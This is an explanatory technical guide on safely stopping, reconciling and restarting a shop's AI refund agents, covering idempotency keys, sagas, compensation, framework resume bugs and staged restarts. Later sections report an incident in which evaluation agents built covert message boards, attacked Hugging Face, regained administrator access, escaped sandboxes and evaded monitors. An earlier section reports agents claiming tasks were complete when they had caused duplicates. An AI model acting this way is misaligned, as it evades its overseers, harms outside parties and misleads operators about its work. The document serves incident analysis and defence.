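The shop voids the 348 assignments for £100 and keeps copies as evidence. Discarding a request doesn't cancel the underlying debt, so the shop also records that it still owes each of those customers £10. It then turns to the 12, because each of them will move to another row once the provider answers.

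### Asking the receiver

The shop can look up each of the 12 refunds by its idempotency key, which the gateway logged. If the provider reports a payment, that refund is settled. If the provider has no record of one, the request may have been lost or may still be in transit.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking alone can't distinguish a lost request from a delayed one. Suppose an agent checks with the provider and, if it finds no refund, sends another within 60 seconds. This works if the first request was lost. If it was delayed by five minutes, the agent sees the same thing during those 60 seconds, so it sends the second refund and the customer gets both. In general, a rule that always replaces a lost request within *T* seconds will duplicate any request delayed by more than *T + λ*, where *λ* is the time a completed payment takes to appear in the provider's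 records.

Li also tested agents on six simulated services, including billing and email. The test software injected faults and kept its own ledger of every effect. Over 25,930 runs with nine models, the results depended heavily on the type of fault. When a request had gone through and only the reply was lost, the six frontier models caused a duplicate in 0.5% of runs, because they checked before resending. When the request was still in flight, they caused a duplicate in 56% of runs. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest duplicate rate for that fault, at 25%.

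All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before resending still caused a duplicate. Nearly all had allowed for the lag in the service's records, but not for the delay in the request itself. The shop should therefore ask the provider about pending requests too, since a search of completed payments would miss them. Agents did better when a service offered no way to check, causing duplicates in 13% of runs, compared with about 30% where they could check. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation could see what had happened.

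It also shouldn't rely on its refund agents to answer the question. Li's agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate.

Waiting before checking on an interrupted request works if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. When Li delayed every request by 90 seconds, a two-minute wait before checking raised the share of runs that finished without a duplicate from 39% to 99%. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, a one-hour wait reached only 84%. The services and delays were artificial, so these rates don't predict what a particular payment provider would do.

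Suppose the shop's provider rejects any request more than an hour old. The shop waits until all 12 of its refund requests are past that limit, then asks the provider what happened to them. The provider reports that it paid 9 and never received the other 3. This answer is final because the provider would now reject those 3 requests if they arrived.

### Idempotency keys

With an idempotency key, the sender can safely retry a request without knowing what happened the first time. The receiver stores the key with the result of the first request. When the same key arrives again, the receiver returns the stored result and does nothing else. Li proves that resending a request under the same key until an acknowledgement arrives produces exactly one effect, as long as the receiver executes the request for each key at most once.

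The sender has to attach the key to the first attempt, because a network can deliver one request twice without any error, and by then it is too late to add a key. In the original version of Li's test, only the billing service and one social platform accepted keys. Li then added key support to every service that needed it and reran four of the models.

| What happened to the request | Duplicates with keys on few services | Duplicates with keys on every service |
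|---|---:|---:|
| It went through, but the reply was lost | 9% | 4% |
| It went through, but the service returned an error | 21% | 6% |
| It was still in flight | 61% | 9% |
| Half of a batch went through | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% | 7% |

The remaining duplicates came from agents that misused the keys. For delayed requests, none of the 432 cases where an agent resent with the original key produced a duplicate. In 56 cases the first attempt had no key, and 68% of those produced a duplicate. Two agents made up a new key for the retry, and both caused duplicates. Harness code should therefore create the key and keep it fixed, whatever the model writes.

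Automatic retries without idempotency keys can cause more duplicate actions than letting the model handle failed calls. Li tested a wrapper that resends failed calls automatically, as many client libraries do, when only a few services supported keys. The share of runs that finished without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%, because the wrapper resent each call before the model could check whether the first attempt had worked.

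The contents of the key matter too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) computes it as

*k = hash(agent ID, action type, payload, time bucket)*

The payload is the content of the request, and the time bucket is the interval in which the agent sends it. This formula suits an agent that retries within moments. It could fail in the refund run, because a restarted agent might have a new ID and an hour's delay would probably change the time bucket. A key built from the order number and the word "refund" would stay the same despite both changes.

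If a service doesn't accept keys, the paper's software checks whether the action succeeded before retrying. This still leaves what the paper calls a "small window" for duplicates, though Li's results suggest that the window can be large when requests are slow.

An order-number key would also protect the shop when it corrects the amount. Li modelled the billing service on Stripe, a payment company that rejects a repeated key if the details have changed. If the shop's provider does the same, a £10 refund sent under the same key as the original £100 refund will go through only if the £100 refund didn't. If the £10 request arrives first, the provider will reject a late £100 one. This works only while the provider still has the key on record.

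### Compensation and the saga method

The provider paid the nine refunds, but the agents died before the shop could record them or email the customers. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, developed a method for work interrupted between steps like these. They were concerned with database transactions that could run for hours and lock records other users needed. They proposed splitting such a transaction into shorter ones, *T₁* to *Tₙ*, that each take effect separately. A programmer pairs each step with a compensating transaction, *C₁*, *C₂* and so on. The last step doesn't need one if the saga ends with it. The system then guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

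*T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ*

*T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁*

A saga is a job run as a series of steps. Either every step completes, or the job stops after step *j* and the system compensates for the finished steps in reverse order. The system can instead finish the missing steps, which is called forward recovery. Both ways of recovering depend on a log, where the system records each saga command before acting on it.

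A compensation offsets a step without restoring the earlier state. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example, the system cancels a seat reservation by subtracting one from the current number of reservations. Restoring the earlier number would erase bookings other customers had made in the meantime.

For a refund, *T₁* is the payment, *T₂* is the entry in the shop's records and *T₃* is the email. The nine refunds stopped after *T₁*. Forward recovery would record £100 and send an email confirming the wrong amount. Full compensation would reclaim the whole £100, even though the shop owes the customer £10. Neither is right, because the assignment itself was wrong. The shop should record the £100 payment, hold back the email and ask the customer to return £90.

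Compensation also needs its own permission, because the gateway refuses everything sent under the cancelled run. The shop has to issue corrections under a new run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a policy permitting an action should also permit its compensation if the reason for the action later turns out to be false. That would be risky at the shop, because the agents could keep sending requests after the operator had stopped them.

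The order of compensation matters when agents work in parallel. Under Garcia-Molina and Salem's rules, the system first kills every process in the saga. It then compensates for a child process's work before compensating for anything the parent did before creating that child. For an orchestrator, this means undoing the sub-agents' actions before the decisions that led to them. The rules don't set an order between parallel processes, even if one has read the other's data, so the system could correct a wrong refund record before or after correcting the email based on that record. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* lists compensation among interleaved agents as an open problem.

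### Emails, disclosures and failed compensations

Some actions have no real compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem give the example of firing a missile. But they suggest that a second letter explaining the problem can compensate for a mistaken one, and a stop-payment order for a cheque.

The email agent may have told up to 240 customers that their £100 refund was correct. A second email can retract that statement, but a customer may already have spent the money. Disclosures are even harder to put right. If an email had exposed a provider key, the shop could revoke the key, which would make the disclosure mostly harmless. If it had exposed another customer's address, the shop could not undo the disclosure, only limit further use of the address and tell the person affected.

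A compensation can also fail, perhaps because the customer has closed the account or because a bug in the code stops it every time. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest writing a second version that reaches the same result another way, or having a programmer fix the fault and rerun the original. They call manual repair inelegant but practical, since a saga waiting for repair holds no locks. The shop's other orders can continue, even if its waiting list grows long.

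A request to reverse a payment can time out just like the original payment. The shop needs a separate key for each compensation, and has to treat the outcome as unknown if it gets no reply.

### Transactions and rollback for language-model agents

Developers have recently adapted these methods to agents, whose steps nobody knows in advance. *SagaLLM* (2025) saves each operation's inputs, outputs and reasoning, and uses a dependency graph to order the compensations. This lets it compensate for an action even if the agent that took it is gone, as with the shop's refund agents.

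Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026) object in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* that *SagaLLM* relies on a model to choose the compensations and their inputs, and that the model may invent them. Their program logs every tool call as "pending" before running it, and updates the entry when the call ends. If a call fails, the program retries it or looks for another tool, and otherwise compensates for completed calls in reverse order. It takes the compensations from tool descriptions or the developer's settings, and asks a model only as a last resort.

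Perera and colleagues report that, on complex tasks from two benchmarks, their program was 1.5 to 8 times better in speed and token use than recovery planned by a model. These figures don't show how often either method leaves a wrong effect behind. The program also treats any tool with no known compensation as having no side effects, which the team calls a simplification, so an email tool with no "unsend" function would count as harmless. When a compensation fails, the published pseudocode returns an error for the user, apparently without attempting the remaining ones, so one closed account could stop the shop from compensating for the rest.

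Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, try to prevent effects that would be hard to compensate for. Their program sorts effects into three main kinds:

- **Reversible** effects, such as a hotel booking, happen at once, and the program cancels them if the job fails.
- **Bufferable** effects, such as local file changes, wait until the job succeeds.
- **Irreversible** effects, such as emails and money transfers, wait behind a gate until the job succeeds.

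Atomix groups related actions into transactions and numbers the transactions in order. It releases a transaction's delayed effects only when the transaction is complete and no earlier one can still change anything it has read or will change. If a job fails, Atomix labels each effect "clean", "leaked" or "unresolved". "Unresolved" covers failed compensations, which the operator then has to handle.

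The team tested Atomix on 30 customer-service tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1, injecting faults into tool calls at a rate of 30%. With Atomix, 57% of tasks succeeded and left no stray or duplicate effects. Six of the seven alternatives, including one based on saga compensation, scored between 0% and 7%. The seventh, which restored checkpoints and replayed the work, reached 53%, so this test doesn't show a clear difference between it and Atomix. In a further test of the gate for irreversible effects, Atomix blocked all 500 emails that should not have gone out and released all 500 that should have.

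That test assumed the developer had classified every effect correctly. In the refund run, Atomix could have held the payments, but it would have released £100 refunds just as it would £10 ones unless the shop added its own check on the amount. The prototype also runs as a single process, and the team doesn't claim it prevents duplicates in every crash. An operator who kills Atomix midway through releasing payments may still have to ask the provider which ones arrived.

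### Actions repeated on resume

An agent framework can repeat an action even when no reply is lost. Khan's *Stop Means Stop* tested a step that performed an effect and then paused for approval. After the approval, LangGraph and LangGraph.js reran the step from the beginning, so the effect happened twice. If the step had sent a refund before asking a manager to approve an email, the customer would have received two refunds.

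| Framework or engine | Times the effect ran | Why |
|---|---:|---|
| LangGraph | 2 | Restarts the interrupted step from its beginning |
| LangGraph.js | 2 | Same design |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | 1 | Saves completed work in the data it resumes from |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 1 | Saves completed work in the data it resumes from |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | 1 | Restores the step's progress from its saved context |
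| Temporal | 1 | Reads the recorded result from its journal |

Khan reports no result for CrewAI. LangGraph's documentation describes the restart, so a developer who reads it can put the refund in a separate step before the pause. In Khan's 1,000 random workflows, which put effects in their own steps, each completed effect ran only once, although the approval step restarted every time.

Temporal records every activity's result in a journal. Khan shut down the program running a workflow, delivered the approval and started a new copy of the program. The new copy went through the whole history, but took the earlier activity's result from the journal instead of running the activity again. Restate describes the same approach for its own engine.

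If the provider pays the refund but the program stops before recording the reply, the journal has no result to return. Temporal may then retry the activity, depending on its settings, so the refund still needs an idempotency key to prevent a second payment.

LangGraph has a related fault in how it saves finished work. When a task ends, LangGraph saves the task's results and the next checkpoint. In "sync" mode, it hands both jobs to a shared pool of threads without fixing which finishes first. If the program crashes while saving the checkpoint, the results may or may not have reached storage. Khan crashed the program at the same point on different machines. One machine ran the task again and duplicated its effects, while another recovered correctly.

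Khan reported the problem to LangGraph's maintainers, and several other developers reproduced it on different operating systems. Three proposed fixes would make LangGraph save the results before the checkpoint. Until a shop installs such a fix, a clean recovery on a developer's laptop is weak evidence that the server that sends its refunds will also recover cleanly.

### The final refund accounts

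With the provider's answer, the shop can close the accounts for the stopped run.

| Refunds | Customers | Each received | Total overpaid | Total still owed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Confirmed before the stop | 240 | £100 | £21,600 | £0 |
| Paid, but the reply was lost | 9 | £100 | £810 | £0 |
| Never reached the provider | 3 | £0 | £0 | £30 |
| Refused at the gateway | 90 | £0 | £0 | £900 |
| Never dispatched | 258 | £0 | £0 | £2,580 |
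| **Total** | **600** | | **£22,410** | **£3,510** |

The shop overpaid 249 customers by £90 each and still owes 351 customers £10 each. Before it heard from the provider, it had no confirmation for 360 refunds. Resending them all under new keys would have paid nine customers twice, costing another £90 at the corrected amount or £900 at the original amount.

The shop puts the 351 customers on a new list with the amount set to £10. It sends nothing from this list until it has decided how to restart its agents. It uses the email agent's saved outgoing mail to find the customers who received a wrong confirmation and sends them a correction.

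The overpayments take longer to settle, because only the customers can return the money. The shop writes to all 249 and asks for £90 back. It keeps each claim open until the customer repays or the shop writes off the debt, since sending the letter doesn't recover the money.

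## Restarting after every agent has been stopped

The shop still owes 351 customers £10 each and needs its agents to pay them. It is changing the harness that all six agents share, so it has now paused the stock agent too, and none of the agents is running.

Stopping all the agents leaves their plans, permissions and handovers at whatever point they had reached. Restarting the agents can bring back the original harm, and can also fail in unrelated ways.

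### Saved runs and outdated plans

If the shop restarts the orchestrator from its last checkpoint, the orchestrator will pick up the 258 refunds of £100 that it never dispatched. The gateway would refuse them if the run kept its old label, and the operator would see a burst of refusals. If the run had a new label, the operator might not notice a problem until £100 payments started leaving the shop's account.

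Advice conflicts on how much of a retired agent to keep. In IT Brew's *How to decommission an AI agent*, Guy Bourgault of the technology company Concentrix recommends deactivating an agent without fully removing it, and archiving its prompts and context so the company can bring it back quickly. Will Pocknell of Insight, another technology company, describes cleaning up almost everything, as if the agent had never existed. After a harmful run, bringing an agent back quickly is dangerous because the archive contains the £100 assignments, but deleting the archive would destroy evidence. The shop can keep the archive in storage that its agents and supervisor program can't read.

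Even a correct plan can go out of date during a stop. Suppose the shop's staff had paid £10 by hand to each of 20 customers who complained. Agents working from the list of 351 would pay those customers again, at a cost of £200, and idempotency keys wouldn't help because the manual payments didn't carry them. The stock agent could also reorder goods that arrived while it was paused. Every call succeeds in these cases, so the operator can find the error only by comparing the plan with current records.

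### Missing agents and abandoned locks

A restarted agent may wait for a result from another agent that no longer exists. The email agent, for example, could be waiting for a report from a refund agent that the operator killed. It would appear to be running but use almost no tokens, or keep querying the same task number.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes something similar among the agents that attacked Hugging Face. After they lost access, one agent received a "service unavailable" error, attributed it to heavy traffic and decided to wait. Another found that its token had expired and also decided to wait. A missing agent can look much like a slow service to the agent waiting for it. Each wait therefore needs a deadline, and the harness should give a restarted agent a list of the others that have ended. Bourgault suggests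 auditing an agent's last 60 days of activity, including its dealings with other agents, which could show who depends on it.

Credentials that expired during the stop are easier to spot than leftover locks, because the agents' requests fail with login errors. An agent locks a record to prevent other agents from changing it, and a killed agent can't release its locks. The operator then sees orders stuck "in progress" with no agent working on them.

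Developers often use locks that expire on their own, but two agents can then end up working on the same order. Suppose a lock lasts 60 seconds and the operator pauses the agent holding it for 90. A second agent takes the order when the lock expires, and 30 seconds later the first agent resumes work as if it still held the lock. To prevent this, the lock service can give each new holder a higher number, and the database can refuse any write with a lower number than the latest one.

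Two agents can also own the same task if a supervisor program restarts the old agent while the operator starts a replacement. When this happens, the gateway's log shows two agents' names for one order.

METR describes a case in which one agent successfully took over another's job. A shared file disappeared, and the only agent supposed to write to it didn't respond. A second agent announced a countdown, received no objection and uploaded its own copy. When the first agent returned, it thanked the second and held back its own writes. This worked only because the first agent read the message board before writing again. In another case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky step, and none of them answered in time.

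### The restart rush

Restarting many agents at once can overload the server that runs their model. Suppose a larger company restarts 400 agents, each of which has to reload 100,000 tokens of context, and its server can process 2 million tokens a minute. The reload takes

*400 × 100,000 ÷ 2,000,000 = 20 minutes*

If the server shares its capacity equally, all 400 agents finish loading at the same time, so 20 minutes pass before any new work begins. The agents may not have caused this delay before the stop, because they started at different times and the server had stored its results for text it had already processed. After a long stop, the server has probably discarded those results.

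The delay depends on the rate limit. OpenAI first allowed METR's investigators 40 million tokens a minute, at which the reload would take one minute. It later raised their limit to 400 million, which would shorten the reload to six seconds.

Timeouts can turn a 20-minute delay into a permanent failure. Suppose 400 agents share a server, and each needs 100,000 tokens and gets 5,000 a minute. Every request would finish in 20 minutes if the agents waited. But if each agent gives up after 5 minutes and sends its request again, the server discards the 25,000 tokens it has ready for that agent and starts from zero. The server then runs at full capacity without ever finishing a request.

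*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) calls this kind of overload a metastable failure. It separates the trigger that pushes a system into overload from the sustaining effect that keeps it there after the trigger has gone. In the example, the mass restart is the trigger and the retries are the sustaining effect. The paper treats the sustaining effect as the real cause because many different triggers can start the same loop. To break the loop, operators usually have to cut the load sharply or change how clients retry.

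The company's server can complete at most 2,000,000 × 5 ÷ 100,000 = 100 reloads before the timeout, so the company has to hold back at least 300 agents. The paper predates today's agents, but this calculation would be the same for any program that retries.

A staggered restart avoids the loop. The table assumes that agents use no capacity once they have loaded.

| How the 400 agents start | First agents ready after | Last agents ready after |
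|---|---:|---:|
| All at once, no timeout | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| All at once, 5-minute timeout | Never | Never |
| 100 every 5 minutes, 5-minute timeout | 5 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 20 every minute, 5-minute timeout | 1 minute | 20 minutes |

Groups of 20 finish with time to spare, whereas groups of 100 finish exactly at the timeout, so a small slowdown could restart the loop. Staggering doesn't reduce the total time, because the server still has to process 40 million tokens. If the company also reserved half the capacity for agents already at work, the last agents to restart would be ready after 40 minutes. Reloading a 10,000-token summary for each agent would cut the original 20 minutes to 2, but a summary might leave out the instruction that corrected the mistake.

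A central program can time each start exactly, but agents that retry on their own can't coordinate their timing, so developers give them random delays. If the server refuses 400 requests and every harness waits exactly 60 seconds, all 400 requests arrive again at once. Many harnesses double the delay after each failure, a method called exponential backoff, but agents that failed together still retry together. Each harness should therefore retry at a random moment within the delay.

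The delay also has to be long enough. If 400 requests are spread randomly over 20 minutes, they average 20 a minute, which is exactly the server's limit, and chance would push more than two-fifths of the minutes over it. If they are spread over 30 minutes, only about 3% of the minutes would exceed it. The number of attempts needs a limit too, because retries multiply across layers of software. If a tool library, a harness and an orchestrator each make three attempts, one failed action can produce 27 requests.

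### How the message board came back at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI repaired a system that its agents had damaged and restarted the tests they were taking on ExploitGym, which measures hacking skill. The agents' unsanctioned message board was back within a day. This timeline comes mainly from OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August 2026. The rest comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, which conducted its own investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

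| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | Responders trace a security alert to ExploitGym agents using a shared package repository as a message board; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
| Late 4 July | The agents' heavy use makes the repository unavailable |
| 5 July | Responders take it offline, preserve its storage and revoke the agents' credentials |
| 6 July, 01:16 | A rebuilt repository comes online without the old messages |
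| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first of the new agent runs in METR's data begin |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet again |
| 8 July, 16:01 | Agents write the first message on a new board |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI detects further activity, connects it to the attack and stops the evaluations |

Zhan and colleagues say the new board appeared within two days of the halt and the wipe, but that timing fits better if counted from the restart. The board appeared about 19 hours after the new runs began and nearly 63 hours after the rebuilt repository came online. The halt may also have been partial, since METR reports that OpenAI paused "a number of evaluations" and doesn't say that it paused them all.

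OpenAI had rebuilt the repository to fix a security weakness. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), clearing the message board was a side effect. An internal team had seen agents using the board in late May, but the leaders handling the July incident didn't grasp its significance, so they had no reason to make restarting conditional on agents not building another one.

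The conditions that had led agents to build the first board were still there. OpenAI had trained the research model behind most of the activity while the earlier board existed. Many of the tasks may have been impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the new board came from those 198. The rebuilt repository was still a shared service that agents could write to.

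The new agents apparently didn't need any record of the old board. The agent that founded the main board late on 8 July didn't know that others had started a different board hours earlier, so agents probably came up with the idea independently at least twice that day. The main board remained after 13 July, and a later group of agents found it and adopted its method for signing messages. Wiping a board can prevent later agents from adopting its methods, but it doesn't stop them from inventing a new board.

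A brief check after the rebuild would have been falsely reassuring. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the repository failed, but agents got through about 35 hours later.

The attack also continued after many agents stopped at once. According to METR, a large share of the agents on the board stopped together around 01:30 on 12 July, probably because an outside process killed them. All 11 agents that METR ranked as leading coordinators were gone by early that morning. Activity fell, but other agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with the help of material that earlier agents had left in the repository.

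### OpenAI's second stop and staged restart

OpenAI's second stop went much further. On 20 July, responders blocked ExploitGym from running, disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. They also began rebuilding the compromised cluster of machines. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down. On 29 July, OpenAI found and shut down another little-used checkpoint (a saved version of the model) from that family. A list of running agents would not have been enough to find every model that could start new ones.

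The surviving evidence was extensive but incomplete. METR's investigators worked from a copy of the main board that OpenAI made on 20 July, and from about 1,300 transcripts. They saw only one transcript from before the 6 July wipe. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because containers had reset, and none had times for individual actions. METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board between 7 and 13 July. It relied heavily on AI agents to read this material and did not check OpenAI's repairs.

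OpenAI then restarted work in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July the company shut down the container service it used for training, and later resumed some workloads. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI first restored a more limited and secure way to run code, then assessed each workload before letting it resume. In mid-August, OpenAI still had many workloads to move to upgraded environments, and it gave safety work priority.

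OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, though it says this "did not halt all research". Before starting its largest planned run, OpenAI used smaller training runs and evaluations to study the model's behaviour and test its safeguards. This is a staged restart, but the company hasn't published the criteria a workload had to meet.

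### How the September pause ended

On 20 September, OpenAI paused training again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The Associated Press reported at the time that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that, after that pause, it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October. The company announced this on 23 October and says it first completed security tests, made the necessary fixes and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. It also barred internet access before resuming, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

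The tests were more demanding than the early July checks that OpenAI describes. The company had teams of agents try to escape its research environments. Some escaped, reached the live internet and found ways to communicate across barriers, and OpenAI fixed the weaknesses before resuming. It concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Routes that are harder to exploit, or that its monitors would catch, may still exist.

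Outsiders have little evidence for judging the decision to restart. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research disclosed several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

### A restart order for the shop

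The shop can restart in six steps, each with a test that has to pass before the next step begins. The order of the steps follows from the failures described above, and no experiment has compared it with other orders.

| Step | What the shop does | Test before the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove the cause | Corrects the amount and sets the gateway to refuse any refund above £10 | The orchestrator repeats the job on a test system and assigns £10; the gateway refuses a trial £100 refund |
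| 2. Settle open actions | Voids old assignments and saved runs, and rebuilds the list from current records | All 600 original refunds have a known outcome, and no agent can load a £100 assignment |
| 3. Issue new credentials | Gives each agent its own key, revokes the old keys and clears abandoned locks | The old keys fail, and each new key allows only what its agent needs |
| 4. Start read-only | Lets agents read records and propose refunds without sending them | The proposals match the shop's list, and the gateway receives no payment requests |
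| 5. Start a few agents | Lets one refund agent pay 10 customers | The provider confirms 10 refunds of £10, with no repeats |
| 6. Widen | Pays another 50 customers, then the remaining 291 | After each stage, the provider's records match the list |

The gateway's £10 limit matters because the shop may never learn why the orchestrator's model wrote £100. One correct trial doesn't prove the model won't repeat the mistake. OpenAI's experience in July also suggests testing for the harmful behaviour as well as for the weakness that allowed it.

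For the third step, another reason to use separate keys is that they let a company see which agent is making runaway requests, according to Shanti Greene of the AI company AnswerRocket in IT Brew. The shop should avoid issuing one broad key just to get everything running again.

The article in Homeland Security News Wire argues that agents should get no system access until the organisation is sure they will obey an order to stop. The shop gives agents read access sooner, since reading can't move money. It should still run a stop drill with the test provider before it issues a key that can send refunds.

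The read-only stage is the best time to catch an outdated plan, because the agents can't yet pay anyone. They should propose 351 refunds totalling £3,510. If they include a customer whom staff have already paid, the shop can correct the list without losing money.

Ten live refunds should reveal a mistake that affects every payment, and even if the £10 limit also failed, the overpayment would be at most £900. They are much less likely to reveal rare faults. By the same calculation as for the drills, the error rate could still be as high as 26% after ten refunds without an error.

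A small trial can also miss behaviour that appears only among many agents. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in July, and just one of them created the main board. If one agent in 10,000 would do that, a trial with 10 agents would have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A company restarting a large system therefore has to keep watching for the original problem each time it adds more agents.

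The trial also has to last long enough. The refund agent can pay 10 customers in about 10 seconds, but the shop leaves it running overnight in case another forgotten job starts. If any test fails, the operator withdraws the payment keys and returns the agents to read-only work before looking for the cause.

The last 291 refunds take about 97 seconds with all three refund agents running. The stock agent recounts the inventory before it orders anything. The email agent starts last and confirms a refund to a customer only when the payment provider's record shows £10.
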